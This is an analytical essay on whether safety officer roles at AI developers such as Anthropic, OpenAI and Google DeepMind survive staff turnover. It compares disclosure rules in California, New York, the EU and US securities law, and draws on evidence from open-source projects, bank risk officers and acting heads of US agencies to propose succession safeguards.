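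SB 53 allows California's attorney general to seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a company breaks its own framework. Anthropic has a *Frontier Compliance Framework* that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that this second document is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal use of models. Dario Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. If Anthropic let the post of Responsible Scaling Officer lapse, it would break a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy, but it would risk a penalty in California only if the compliance framework contained the same promise.

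New York came closer to requiring a safety post. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required a large developer's safety protocol to "designate senior personnel" responsible for compliance. Amendments finalised in spring 2026 replaced most of that text with provisions modelled on California's, and appear to have removed this requirement. The amended Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement deals mainly with the company's identity and ownership, so New York may learn less from it about who judges the developer's models.

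The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest. Companies sign it voluntarily as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed. In its eighth safety commitment, signatories agree to allocate four responsibilities:

- overseeing how the company manages systemic risks
- managing those risks directly
- supporting and monitoring the people who manage them
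- giving the board, or a similar body, assurance that the measures are adequate

The Code also describes an arrangement that the EU will presume to be good enough. Under this arrangement, executives who run research or product development may manage the risks, but at least one executive who does neither must do the monitoring. Kaplan, as chief science officer, and Mia Glaese, as OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, could manage the risks but could not be the executive who monitors. The Code does not forbid their combined posts, because a company can meet the commitment in another way, but the company must then explain why its own arrangement works.

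Signatories must describe in their frameworks how they allocate these responsibilities, but they can give job titles instead of names. They send an updated framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to deal with systemic risks. The regulator could therefore learn of a reorganisation within a week while the public never hears of it. If a new person takes over a role and the title stays the same, both might remain unaware of the change.

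### Would a safety officer's departure need a Form 8-K?

Companies whose shares trade in the United States must report changes among directors and some officers within four business days, under Item 5.02 of Form 8-K. For a resignation, the four days start when the person gives notice, which may be weeks before the last day at work.

The rule covers departures of directors, the president and the principal executive, financial, accounting and operating officers. It also covers departures of "named executive officers", normally the chief executive, the finance chief and the three highest-paid of the other executive officers.

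A safety officer who isn't a director could usually qualify only through this last group. She would need a policy-making role that made her an executive officer, and she would have to be among the three best paid. The $555,000 a year plus equity that OpenAI offered its Head of Preparedness was probably not enough, since the company had many better-paid executives. The rule on appointments leaves out the best-paid group, so a company could appoint a safety officer without reporting it, even if it would later have to report her departure.

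A founder is more likely to qualify, but if the founder also holds another executive post, giving up only the safety role would probably not require a report. McCandlish was still chief technology officer when he handed the RSO's duties to Kaplan. Even if Anthropic had been listed and he had been one of its best-paid executives, the company would probably have had nothing to report, because he would have kept the position that made him an executive officer. The same would be true if Kaplan gave up the RSO's duties and remained chief science officer.

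If the rule had applied to Candela and he had given notice on the day he left, OpenAI would have had to report his exit by 28 March 2025, and the public would have known 17 days earlier than it did.

The form requires much more disclosure about directors. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations or policies, the company must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director wrote about it. When a board appoints a new director between shareholder elections, the company must also report which committees the director is expected to join. Outsiders would learn promptly if a new director joined Anthropic's safety and risk committee, or if Liddell left the board because he thought a model was too dangerous. The form would not require the company to report an RSO's resignation, even if the RSO resigned for the same reason.

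Alphabet, Google's parent company, already files these reports, but the leaders of Google DeepMind's safety councils are almost certainly too far down its hierarchy for the rule to cover them. Anthropic's duty to file begins when its registration takes effect, and The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* gave 16 November 2026 as the reported date of the share sale. The rule would normally apply to OpenAI only after it lists its own shares.

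| Rule | Must a safety post exist? | Must the company name its holder? | Must it report a new holder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No; it must publish material changes to the framework within 30 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| EU Code of Practice | The company must allocate responsibilities, but can choose the posts | No; a title is enough | Only if the framework changes; the AI Office then gets the new text within five business days |
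| Form 8-K, Item 5.02 | No | Only if the holder is a director or a covered officer | Publicly, within four business days, for directors and some officers |

### What Anthropic told investors about its key people

American rules require a company selling shares to the public for the first time to give investors biographies of its directors and executive officers. It must also identify other employees, such as research scientists, whom it expects to make a significant contribution to the business. The second requirement mostly ends once the company is listed, so the prospectus may be the only filing in which it has to name a safety lead below executive rank.

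The key people in Anthropic's prospectus are mainly the founders. Kaplan and McCandlish, the two people Anthropic has named as RSO, are both among the seven who control the special voting share. International Business Times reports that if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company cancels the share without payment. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) adds that if the founders cannot agree, their votes follow those of the other shareholders. The RSO's post has no such fallback rules.

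The prospectus also revealed that the founders' group does not include Ben Mann, whom Anthropic had long presented as a co-founder. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company as saying, "It's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder." Securities filings can correct the public picture of who matters at a company because investors can sue over misleading filings.

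The public learned some of this information late. Anthropic submitted its first draft confidentially on 1 June, 147 days before the public filing (Anthropic, 2026). According to The Legal 500, that draft left control with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the founders' share appeared only in a later version. Anthropic therefore planned a big change in who would control the company while outsiders still thought the Trust would. Outsiders can now reconstruct the change because all seven drafts are public.

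Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei's reputation is also among the risks to the business. This is a different kind of key-person dependence, since investors may worry about the chief executive's standing with customers and governments without asking who else approves a Risk Report.

News coverage did little to connect the founders with the safety role. The profile of Kaplan in Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders* goes back to his secondary school but does not mention that he became RSO. The amended prospectus puts his holding at 242,351,170 shares, according to Financial Express, but outsiders have to infer from indirect evidence whether he still holds the safety post.

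### What outside trackers record

Several organisations compare AI developers' safety practices. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, experts grade companies on more than 30 indicators, including some on governance and accountability. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates risk management in more detail and looks for roles and bodies such as an executive risk officer and a board risk committee. METR compares the published frameworks, and the Midas Project watches companies' web pages for changes to their safety policies.

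These trackers are good at finding a missing policy or a promise that a company has quietly deleted, but they mostly record whether a role exists, not who fills it or since when. A company could get the same credit for one safety officer who stayed three years as for three who stayed eight months each with long gaps between them.

If changes happen at random times, readers of a scorecard published every six months wait three months on average to learn of one, and they can miss a short tenure entirely. Scandinaro seems to have led all of OpenAI's preparedness work for just under six months, from 3 February to the end of July 2026. A scorecard published in January and August would have listed no overall head either time, and its readers might have concluded that OpenAI had never filled the post.

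More frequent checks would help only if companies kept their pages up to date. A tracker that copied Google DeepMind's website every day in early 2026 would have listed Lila Ibrahim's old title for at least two months.

A more useful tracker could be a simple table of posts, holders, start dates and end dates, with a source for each. End dates would be the hardest to find, since a company that announces an appointment rarely announces when it ends. The tracker's maintainers would have to ask companies every few weeks whether each person was still in post, and publish any refusals to answer.

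### The case against publishing names

Some safety staff have good reasons to keep their names off a public list. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees to stay inside its San Francisco offices after a threat that the company linked to a former member of an activist group. A person whose job is to approve dangerous models could anger both people who want AI development to stop and customers who want fewer restrictions.

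Spies and criminals might also want to know who holds these roles. Anthropic warned investors that outsiders could pressure its employees to share sensitive data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Reviewers who know a model's weaknesses would be obvious targets, and a published list would make them easier to identify.

The worry that naming safety staff helps rivals recruit them is less convincing. John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024, and Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, later joined Thinking Machines, a start-up. Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. Rival companies evidently know whom they want to hire, and many of those people describe their jobs on LinkedIn, so secrecy mainly keeps the names from outsiders who aren't recruiting.

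Scapegoating is a more serious problem. Suppose an adviser recommends against a release, the chief executive goes ahead, and the model helps someone attack a hospital. If the public knows only the adviser's name and title, it may blame her, and confidentiality may prevent her from saying what she advised. OpenAI's Heads of Preparedness were especially exposed to this because they had a prominent title and no written power to stop a launch. Publishing a post's powers along with the holder's name would reduce the risk, although many people would read only the name.

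Publicity can also distort an ordinary career move. A day after Candela wrote cheerfully about becoming an intern, an article about him ran under the headline "Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly". If OpenAI had announced the change itself in March and said who was taking over, the move would have been much less newsworthy.

These objections are strongest for junior reviewers and ordinary committee members, and weak for someone like Kaplan, whose name and shareholding are already in a prospectus. For posts in between, a company could give the name to a regulator in confidence and tell the public only whether the post is filled, since when, whether the holder is permanent, and what other job the holder has. In 2025, this would have revealed within days that OpenAI had no Head of Preparedness, without identifying any employee. The drawback is that outsiders could not judge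 the holder's experience for themselves.

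## Evidence on whether role-based safeguards outlast their holders

If written roles protect safeguards from turnover, then after a safety officer leaves, checks that a rule assigns to her post should continue at the same rate and just as strictly, while those that relied on her own knowledge or standing should decline. AI developers have had too few handovers to settle whether this is true, but researchers have studied related questions in open-source software, banking and government.

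### What would count against the hypothesis

The hypothesis fails if written checks decline as much as unwritten ones, because writing them down then gives no protection. It also fails if unwritten checks last as long as written ones, because a company then doesn't need written rules.

Suppose an officer completes 95% of the required assessments on time and also discusses 20 training plans a quarter with researchers, which no rule requires. The hypothesis passes if her successor completes 93% of the assessments and discusses eight plans, but fails if he completes only 40% of the assessments.

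Three measures would show most of what matters:

- assessments completed on time, as a share of those required
- releases delayed or restricted, as a share of those reviewed
- exceptions granted, meaning cases in which the officer lets a team skip a requirement

The share of assessments finished on time, the number of releases delayed and the number of exceptions granted can each mislead when used alone to judge whether a safeguard has outlasted its holder. A successor could finish every assessment on time by asking fewer questions, or delay fewer releases because the models have become safer. Exceptions could fall to zero because the company has dropped the requirement that teams kept asking to skip.

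When Anthropic announced its first change of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), from Sam McCandlish to Jared Kaplan, it also lengthened the testing interval to six months. A round of tests that finished three days late under McCandlish would have been nearly three months early under the new interval. A better record of punctuality under Kaplan would therefore be weak evidence about how the two men did the job.

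It is also hard to compare an officer with her successor when each has handled only a few releases. For example, one officer might delay three of ten releases and her successor one of ten. If the two were equally strict and the four delays fell at random among the 20 releases, the successor would still have one delay or none 29% of the time. A company that launches a major model every eight weeks needs about a year and a half to make ten releases, roughly twice as long as any of OpenAI's Heads of Preparedness has run that work.

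### Five cases at AI developers

The public record allows only a rough comparison because none of the three companies publishes these measures for both before and after a handover.

| Case | Did the role survive? | Did the function continue? | Did its powers change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSO, after the handover announced in October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Wider duties, but a looser standard to apply since February 2026 |
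| OpenAI's Head of Preparedness, 2024 to 2026 | Off and on; unclear since July 2026 | Yes, largely through other people | It had almost no written powers to lose |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), after its change of chair in February 2025 | Yes | Yes, according to OpenAI | Perhaps; "may be reviewed" has appeared where review was compulsory |
| Google DeepMind's councils, 2025 to 2026 | Yes, as of March 2026 | Not visible from outside | The safety framework stopped naming them in September 2025 |
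| OpenAI's Superalignment team, after Ilya Sutskever lost his influence in November 2023 | No; OpenAI closed it in May 2024 | Partly; OpenAI reassigned the staff | The promise of computing power seems to have lapsed |

Superalignment best fits the pessimistic half of the hypothesis. The team's access to computing power had depended on a founder's standing, and that access got worse once he lost his standing.

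OpenAI went on assessing models for more than ten months with no one in the preparedness post. The written duty to review models belonged to SAG, which still had members and a chair, so the case supports the hypothesis if we look at who held that duty. It seems to contradict the hypothesis only if we consider the prominent title alone.

Anthropic has also kept a voluntary promise about safety reporting. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to report on the risk of sabotage by every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold that would have made a similar document compulsory, but it published the sabotage report anyway. Anthropic explained that ruling out the threshold required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Kaplan had probably been RSO throughout, so this is a useful baseline for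 a future handover, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would keep such promises without him.

These five cases are weak evidence. Three come from one company, and the same events affected more than one case. "Yes" in the third column mostly means that a company said it had done the work.

While people were changing jobs, Anthropic also rewrote its policies in October 2024, and OpenAI rewrote its own in the spring of 2025. If reviews became stricter or looser afterwards, the new people and the new rules would explain the change equally well.

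The direction of selection bias in the known cases is also unclear. Journalists write about departures that look like trouble, so smooth handovers may be missing, but companies have little reason to publicise a check that stopped when someone left.

### When software projects lose their core developers

Programmers describe key-person dependence in terms of a project's "truck factor", the smallest number of developers who would have to be hit by a truck, or quit, before the project got into serious trouble.

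In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) measured dependence on key developers in 1,932 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They estimated how well each developer knew each file based on who had created it and who had changed it since. They defined a project's core developers as the smallest group who were the main contributors to at least half its files. In 57% of the projects, this group was one person.

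The researchers counted a developer as gone if their last contribution came at least a year before the project's most recent one. They counted a project as having survived the loss of its whole core team if at least one new person later became a core developer. In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the study on a much larger and less select group of projects.

| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
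|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932, from the most popular in six programming languages | 36,464, with at least 20 "stars" from users and ten contributors |
| Lost all core developers at least once | 315 (16%) | 32,689 (90%) |
| Survived, as a share of those | 41% | 27% |
| Recoveries that relied on a single new core developer | 86% | 96% |
| Age of surviving projects when the core team left | Younger than the others | Older than the others |

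The gap between 16% and 90% is too large to attribute to popularity alone without more evidence. Avelino and colleagues excluded projects explicitly labelled as unmaintained, which would have lowered their figure. Nourry and colleagues counted a developer as gone after a year without contributions, so they may have included projects whose developers had finished the work. The two studies' findings also differ on whether older projects recover more often. In both studies, most projects that lost their core team did not recover, and those that did usually came to depend on one person again.

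The one-year cutoff for counting a developer as gone is also imperfect. Avelino and colleagues tested it and found that it would have wrongly classed 18% of core developers as gone at some point, because they later came back.

These studies are mainly evidence about person-dependent work, since few volunteers have a written duty to maintain a project and usually nobody can order someone to take over. An AI company can appoint and pay a new safety officer, so it should fill a post far more often than 27% or 41% of the time. Two maintainers who answered the survey by Avelino and colleagues likewise said that abandonment was less of a worry for projects backed by a company.

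But a new maintainer can read everything the previous developers wrote, because the code is public, while a new safety officer may have no record of why her predecessor found a test unconvincing. Users also complain when software breaks, whereas hardly anyone outside an AI company can tell that an objection was never raised.

The projects that failed to find a new core developer still received a median of 126 contributions after the core team left, compared with 505 in the projects that recovered. Minor contributors kept fixing things, but nobody took charge of the whole project. An AI company could likewise keep publishing safety reports after losing the only person who understood how the tests fitted together, so a steady flow of reports is weak evidence that the safeguard has survived.

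In the survey, five of the 27 new core developers who described the barriers they faced when taking over mentioned difficulty getting access to the main repository, in some cases because the old maintainers had disappeared. More than half of the surviving projects recovered entirely through people who had contributed before the core team left.

### Risk officers in American banks

Banks have had chief risk officers long enough for researchers to compare strong ones with weak ones. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the risk function's standing at 74 large American banks. The index covers whether the bank has a chief risk officer, whether that officer is among the five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's, how often the board's risk committee meets, and whether the committee's members have banking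 experience.

One of the study's three risk measures was tail risk, which reflects how badly a bank's shares do on the worst days of the year. In this first version of the study, when a bank's index rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), its tail risk the next year was 0.62 standard deviations lower. Permanent differences between banks can't explain the result, because the researchers compared each bank with itself over time.

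Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012) covers 72 banks that held 78% of American banking assets. Banks that scored higher on its index of risk management strength in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also pay its risk officer well, even if the officer did not cause the caution. Some evidence supports this explanation, since banks with high tail risk in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the next decade, which suggests a lasting culture of risk-taking. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further statistical tests that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole association, though they concede that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

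The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a better test of cause and effect. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) studied 94 banks from 2005 to 2015, comparing those that the law forced to make these changes with those that already met the requirements. If risk fell by the same amount in both groups, the new committees and officers probably made no difference.

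This test found no effect from the risk committees and weak evidence that the chief risk officers increased risk. A comparison of banks just above the size limits with banks just below them also found no effect. Risk fell strongly after the law passed, so a before-and-after comparison would have wrongly credited the new officers with the drop. A study that compared OpenAI before and after it appointed a Head of Preparedness could easily be misleading in the same way.

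Balasubramanyan and colleagues also describe earlier research with discouraging results. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that banks increased their use of risky derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer, perhaps because having one made managers feel entitled to take more risk. Hines and Peters concluded that risk committees formed voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 were largely symbolic.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the index measured how important the officer was, while the later study mainly recorded whether the bank had anyone with "risk" in their title. The public biographies it used did not show whether an officer had the required expertise or reported directly to the chief executive and the committee. The later study suggests that other aspects of risk management may matter more than having the post.

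The bank studies give AI developers good reason not to treat a title as a safeguard, but they provide little direct evidence about succession, because neither followed what happened when a risk officer left. If a bank replaced a risk officer who was among its best-paid executives with someone on a much lower salary, the post would survive but the bank's score on the index would fall. The index therefore treats some of the holder's standing as part of the safeguard, which counts somewhat against the hope that written powers are enough.

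Researchers also have better data on banks. Bank shares trade on about 250 days a year, so even the worst 5% of days leaves 12 or 13 returns to average. An AI company might go years without a catastrophe whether its safety officer was good or bad.

### Acting officials in US agencies

Studies of American government agencies provide the closest evidence on vacant safety posts. The president nominates the heads of many agencies and the Senate confirms them. When an agency has no confirmed head, an acting official normally does the work, usually for up to 210 days, though the law allows longer in several situations. Researchers still call the post vacant, even though the acting official holds most of its powers.

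Comparing two US agencies during the first Trump administration can separate the effects of vacancies from those of turnover. The Department of Veterans Affairs had four secretaries, acting or confirmed, but its top post was vacant for only about four months in four years. The workplace safety agency had a single acting head and no confirmed one for the whole term. If turnover were the problem, Veterans Affairs should have suffered more than the safety agency. If vacancies were the problem, the safety agency should have suffered more.

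*Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (Piper and Lewis, 2022) used a 2020 survey that asked senior officials how well their own agencies carried out their missions. Across 76 agencies, each year of vacancy was associated with a rating 0.07 to 0.13 points lower, on a scale where agencies' averages ranged from 2.8 to 4.9. Turnover had no clear effect.

In *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance*, Richardson, Piper and Lewis (2025) compared performance ratings for 125 agencies. Because people may flatter their own agency, the study used ratings that officials gave to other agencies they worked with, adjusted for how generously each official used the scale. A year of vacancy was associated with a performance score 0.14 to 0.17 lower, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The result held when the study excluded agencies on which Democrats and Republicans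 disagreed.

More changes of leader went with slightly higher scores, once the researchers accounted for the length of the vacancies. This fits the optimistic half of the hypothesis, since replacing the person seems to do little harm if the post is properly filled. The harm appears when someone holds the post only temporarily, even though temporary holders have mostly the same written powers as permanent ones.

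The Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal civil service, has long had a backlog of retirement claims because staff process them by hand in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania. Kathleen McGettigan, an experienced career official, was its acting director from January to June 2021. She could keep the agency running, but nobody could replace the manual system in six months, and staff had little reason to start a project that her successor might cancel. In Piper and Lewis's data, acting agency heads lasted 10 to 11 months on average, about half as long as confirmed ones.

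An acting safety officer would face the same difficulty with work that takes a year, such as building a new laboratory test for biological risk. She could still sign off routine assessments, so those might continue on time while the tests they rely on became outdated.

The damage also seems to accumulate more slowly as a vacancy continues, possibly because staff start treating a long-serving acting head as permanent. By rough calculation from the rounded results of Richardson and colleagues, an agency's score drops by about 0.29 in the first year of a vacancy, 0.18 in the second and 0.06 in the third. OpenAI's 316-day gap without a Head of Preparedness would fall entirely within the first year, when the drop is largest, although OpenAI relied on a committee rather than an acting head.

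These numbers warrant caution, partly because both studies use the same survey, which only 9.1% of the officials completed. A president who doesn't care about an agency's work may also leave it without a leader, and his neglect could hurt its performance in other ways. Both studies control for the president's priorities, but only roughly. Piper and Lewis calculate that an unmeasured factor would make their result statistically uncertain if it explained only a little over 5% of the remaining variation in both vacancies and performance, but would have to explain about 26% to remove the effect altogether.

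The comparison with AI companies is also imperfect. Senate confirmation gives an agency head public authority that no AI safety officer has, so the difference between acting and permanent holders may be smaller at a company. The surveys also rated whole agencies, not the strictness of particular checks. The finding about short time horizons probably applies well to AI companies, though probably not with the same effect size. Even an effect of the same size, a fifth of a standard deviation, would be almost impossible for outsiders to notice at a single company.

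### When the post survives without its powers

A focus on vacancies and successors arguably misses the easiest way to weaken a safeguard. A company can keep the officer, the title and the office but amend the rules until the officer has no grounds to refuse anything. If we measured only whether the post had survived, we would count that safeguard as intact.

The AI cases make this a serious objection. Google DeepMind's councils continued after the company's safety framework stopped mentioning them, Anthropic's RSO role remained after the original promise to pause ended, and SAG may lose its right to review every covered release but continue to exist.

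The bank research also supports the critic, since the officers that the law forced banks to appoint had no measurable benefit. Ellul and Yerramilli themselves had suggested that banks might appoint risk managers "without giving them any real powers, merely to satisfy bank supervisors".

The survival of a post still matters, although the critic is right that it is a poor measure of the safeguard. Readers can compare two versions of a published framework and ask why a council is no longer named, but they have no such record when a chief executive stops listening to a safety officer. A company can also give new powers to a post that still exists. Anthropic could give the RSO approval of Risk Reports because it still had an RSO, whereas the Superalignment team no longer existed to ask for the rest of its computing power.

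Counting an officer's powers would make some amendments look like losses when they are improvements. For example, removing an old rule that delayed harmless models or made staff spend months on a useless test could leave the officer with fewer grounds for refusal without making the public less safe.

A better measure would hold the cases constant while changing the rules and the officer. A company could collect the evidence from 20 difficult release decisions and ask an old and a new officer to judge each one, first under the old policy and then under the current one. The results might look like this:

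| Releases stopped or delayed, out of 20 | Old officer | New officer |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 8 | 7 |
| Current rules | 5 | 3 |

In this invented example, the post exists under all four combinations of officer and rules, but the number of releases stopped falls from eight with the old officer and old rules to three with the new officer and current rules. Most of the fall comes from the rules, which would have reduced the number from eight to five even if the old officer had stayed. Replacing her reduces it by one under the old rules and by two under the current ones, because looser rules leave more to the officer's judgment. An amendment can therefore make a safeguard more dependent on its holder without changing the post. Outside experts would still have to judge whether the five releases that were no longer stopped should have been.

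The distinction between rules and people also blurs over time, because people can change the rules. At Anthropic, the RSO and the chief executive propose changes to the policy together, so a new officer can help rewrite the duties they inherit. A written check may protect the company well in the three months after a departure but poorly over three years. Any test of the hypothesis should state the period it covers and examine the time before the first amendment separately.

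Anthropic is well placed to try the 20-case exercise, since McCandlish and Kaplan both still appear to be at the company. It would need to choose cases that neither man had ruled on, or they might remember what they decided. They would also know that their rulings would not affect what ships, and an officer can more easily be strict when a refusal has no consequences for the company.

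## How to design safety roles that withstand turnover

Banks, drug companies and governments also rely on officers who may have to stop something their superiors want, and those officers leave too. The rules these institutions use cover most of the gaps in AI developers' safety frameworks. All of the rules have drawbacks, and several have failed in ways developers should understand before copying them.

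### Appointment and removal by the board

A chief executive who can dismiss the safety officer alone can end her refusals by removing her. The Basel Committee's 2015 principles for banks address a similar risk by recommending that the board or its risk committee approve the chief risk officer's appointment and dismissal and review the officer's pay and budget. A bank that removes the officer should generally disclose this and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

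A rule that protects a safety officer from dismissal should also protect her budget, because a chief executive who can't dismiss her can still take away half her staff. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a leader, but it couldn't get the computing power the company had publicly promised.

The main drawback is delay. If the officer turns out to be incompetent and the board meets once a quarter, the company may keep her three months longer than it should. A risk committee of three directors could hold a call the next day.

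Governance researchers have proposed such committees for AI developers. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues asked AI governance experts about 50 safety practices, including a permanent board committee to oversee risk, and the 51 respondents on average agreed with every one. Despite this support, the committees that American law required banks to set up had no measurable effect on risk. A vote on the officer's dismissal would at least give a committee a specific duty.

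Directors may simply follow the chief executive, who usually knows more about the models than they do. At a company run by its founders, some directors may also owe the chief executive their seats. Requiring directors to explain a dismissal publicly helps a little, because it gives them a reason to ask for a good explanation first.

### Job protection and conflicts of interest

Article 38 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects data protection officers, who monitor whether an organisation handles personal data lawfully. These officers take no instructions about how to do this work and report directly to the highest level of management. Their organisation may not dismiss or penalise them for doing it. Without the ban on penalties, a company could keep a troublesome officer but cut her pay.

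An employer can try to get around the ban by giving another reason for the dismissal. Germany makes this harder by requiring just cause for any dismissal of the officer. It also protects her employment for a year after she leaves the role, and with that year's salary guaranteed, she can afford to refuse her employer more often.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the German rule in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). X-FAB and related companies had appointed FC, an employee, as their data protection officer in 2015. He also chaired the works council, which represents employees. The companies dismissed him as data protection officer in December 2017 at the request of the state's data protection authority. X-FAB argued that the two roles conflicted.

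The court accepted that a country may require just cause for dismissing an officer, but this protection must not keep in place an officer who lacks the necessary skills or has a conflict of interest. The court held that a conflict may exist if the officer's other duties involve deciding the objectives and methods of data processing, because she would then be reviewing her own decisions. National courts must judge this case by case.

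*Two hats, many clashes*, by the law firm Matheson, gives a data protection officer who is also chief operating officer or chief technology officer as a common example of a conflict of interest. The GDPR doesn't govern AI safety officers, but its test is easy to adapt: the safety officer should not decide the objectives and methods of training. Sam McCandlish, who was both Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief technology officer, would probably have failed this test. Jared Kaplan, as chief science officer, probably would too.

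A company could also use a conflict-of-interest rule to remove its safety officer. It could put her in charge of a research team in March, then dismiss her in June because she now has a conflict. To prevent this, the rule should require the company to take away the other job before dismissing her.

Protection through the courts is also slow. The CJEU ruled more than five years after FC's dismissal, and it left the German courts to decide whether he had a conflict of interest. The risk of a lawsuit may deter a dismissal, but a lawsuit can't settle in time who signs off on a model due for release within days.

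### Regulatory approval and written handover

A board may still choose someone unqualified or too obliging. Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, in place since 2016, banks and insurers need a regulator's approval before they appoint anyone to certain senior posts, including chief risk officer.

The regime has a "12-week rule" for vacancies that are temporary or that the firm could not reasonably have foreseen. Until this year, someone could fill in without approval for 12 weeks, and the firm had to apply and get a decision within that time. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) relaxed the rule from 24 April. Firms now have 12 weeks to submit a complete application, and the regulators have up to three more months to decide. The candidate can do the job in the meantime, according to the law firm HFW.

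Temporary cover can therefore last nearly six months. It is likely to be shorter in practice, because the Prudential Regulation Authority's median decision time fell from 62 days to 28 in a year. With a 28-day decision, a firm that applied on the last permitted day would need about 16 weeks of cover.

Several firms wanted 24 to 26 weeks to apply. The regulator refused because a longer limit might come to seem normal and weaken succession planning. It also holds interim managers to the same conduct rules as permanent ones, but considers how long they have been in the job when judging what they should have done. An acting safety officer at an AI company could reasonably work on the same terms.

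The Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two regulators involved, reports that it decided 94.7% of applications for approval within two months. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* proposes a shorter legal deadline, and the other regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, is considering which posts could do without prior approval.

One firm warned that approval could create a "closed shop" if regulators favoured people who had already held senior posts. This worry would be greater in AI, where only a handful of people have ever judged whether a frontier model was safe to release. A government would also need staff who could judge candidates well, and would compete with AI companies to hire them.

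AI developers can adopt handover rules without a regulator requiring them. British banks and larger investment firms must take reasonable steps to give a new senior manager the information needed to do the job from the start, including information about unresolved problems. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) does not list handover among the main changes.

A log that a safety officer updates every week is safer than a handover note written just before leaving. The note takes perhaps two days to write, but an officer who leaves in anger or falls ill may never write one, and company lawyers may discourage frank notes that could later appear in court.

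### A deputy who is already in post

EU medicines law requires companies to have continuous access to a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines' side effects. They must also document who covers when that person is absent. A report of a dangerous side effect can arrive on any day, so the rules don't allow for a gap while the company looks for a replacement.

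American law goes further and makes one deputy the default for federal posts that need Senate confirmation. Under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, the "first assistant" steps in when the holder dies or resigns, unless the president chooses someone else from certain groups of officials.

Recent litigation shows why the deputy should be in place before the vacancy. The attorney general can appoint an interim US attorney, the top federal prosecutor in a district, for 120 days. After that, the local judges can keep that person or choose another. Judges in northern New York declined to keep John Sarcone. The attorney general then made him first assistant, the office's deputy, so that he could become acting US attorney from that position. CBS News' *Appeals court says federal prosecutor who subpoenaed Letitia James was unlawfully appointed* reports that an appeals court ruled 2–1 in August 2026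 that this was unlawful, because he had not been first assistant when the vacancy arose.

In New Jersey, the judges chose the first assistant, Desiree Grace, to lead the US attorney's office. Law & Crime's *Kari Lake recycles losing Trump DOJ arguments and gets smacked down* reports that she was then fired and that the attorney general gave her job to Alina Habba, whose term as interim US attorney was ending. The courts later found that Habba could not lawfully act as US attorney.

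An AI company's chief executive who expects the safety officer to refuse a release could do the same by replacing her deputy in May and dismissing her in June. The new deputy would have been in place when the vacancy arose, as the American appeals court required, but would still be the chief executive's choice. A deputy therefore needs the same protection from removal as the officer.

A good deputy is expensive and mostly idle, but a company could ask her to audit a few of the officer's past decisions each quarter. This would keep her informed and give the board a second opinion.

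### Time limits on acting service

Without a time limit, a company can keep a weak acting officer for years. The precedents differ on how long the limit is and who takes over when it expires.

| Rule | Limit on temporary cover | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| UK 12-week rule, since April 2026 | 12 weeks to apply, then until the regulator decides | The firm needs an approved holder |
| US Vacancies Act | 210 days, with extensions for nominations | For posts below agency head, only the agency head may perform the exclusive duties |
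| Interim US attorney | 120 days | District judges may keep the interim holder or choose another |

OpenAI went 316 days without a Head of Preparedness, which would have exceeded all three limits, although it left the post empty instead of appointing an acting head.

An AI developer should not copy the second row, because it would let the safety officer's boss sign in her place. The third row is a better model because the choice passes to someone outside the management line. At Anthropic, this could be the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if it has enough trustees to act.

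A time limit on an acting appointment also fails if the person can drop the title and keep doing the job. Nancy Berryhill, the acting head of the US Social Security Administration, reached her time limit in November 2017. After a government watchdog reported this the following March, she dropped the acting title but kept leading the agency from her permanent job as a deputy commissioner. She was able to use the title again in April, when the president nominated a permanent commissioner.

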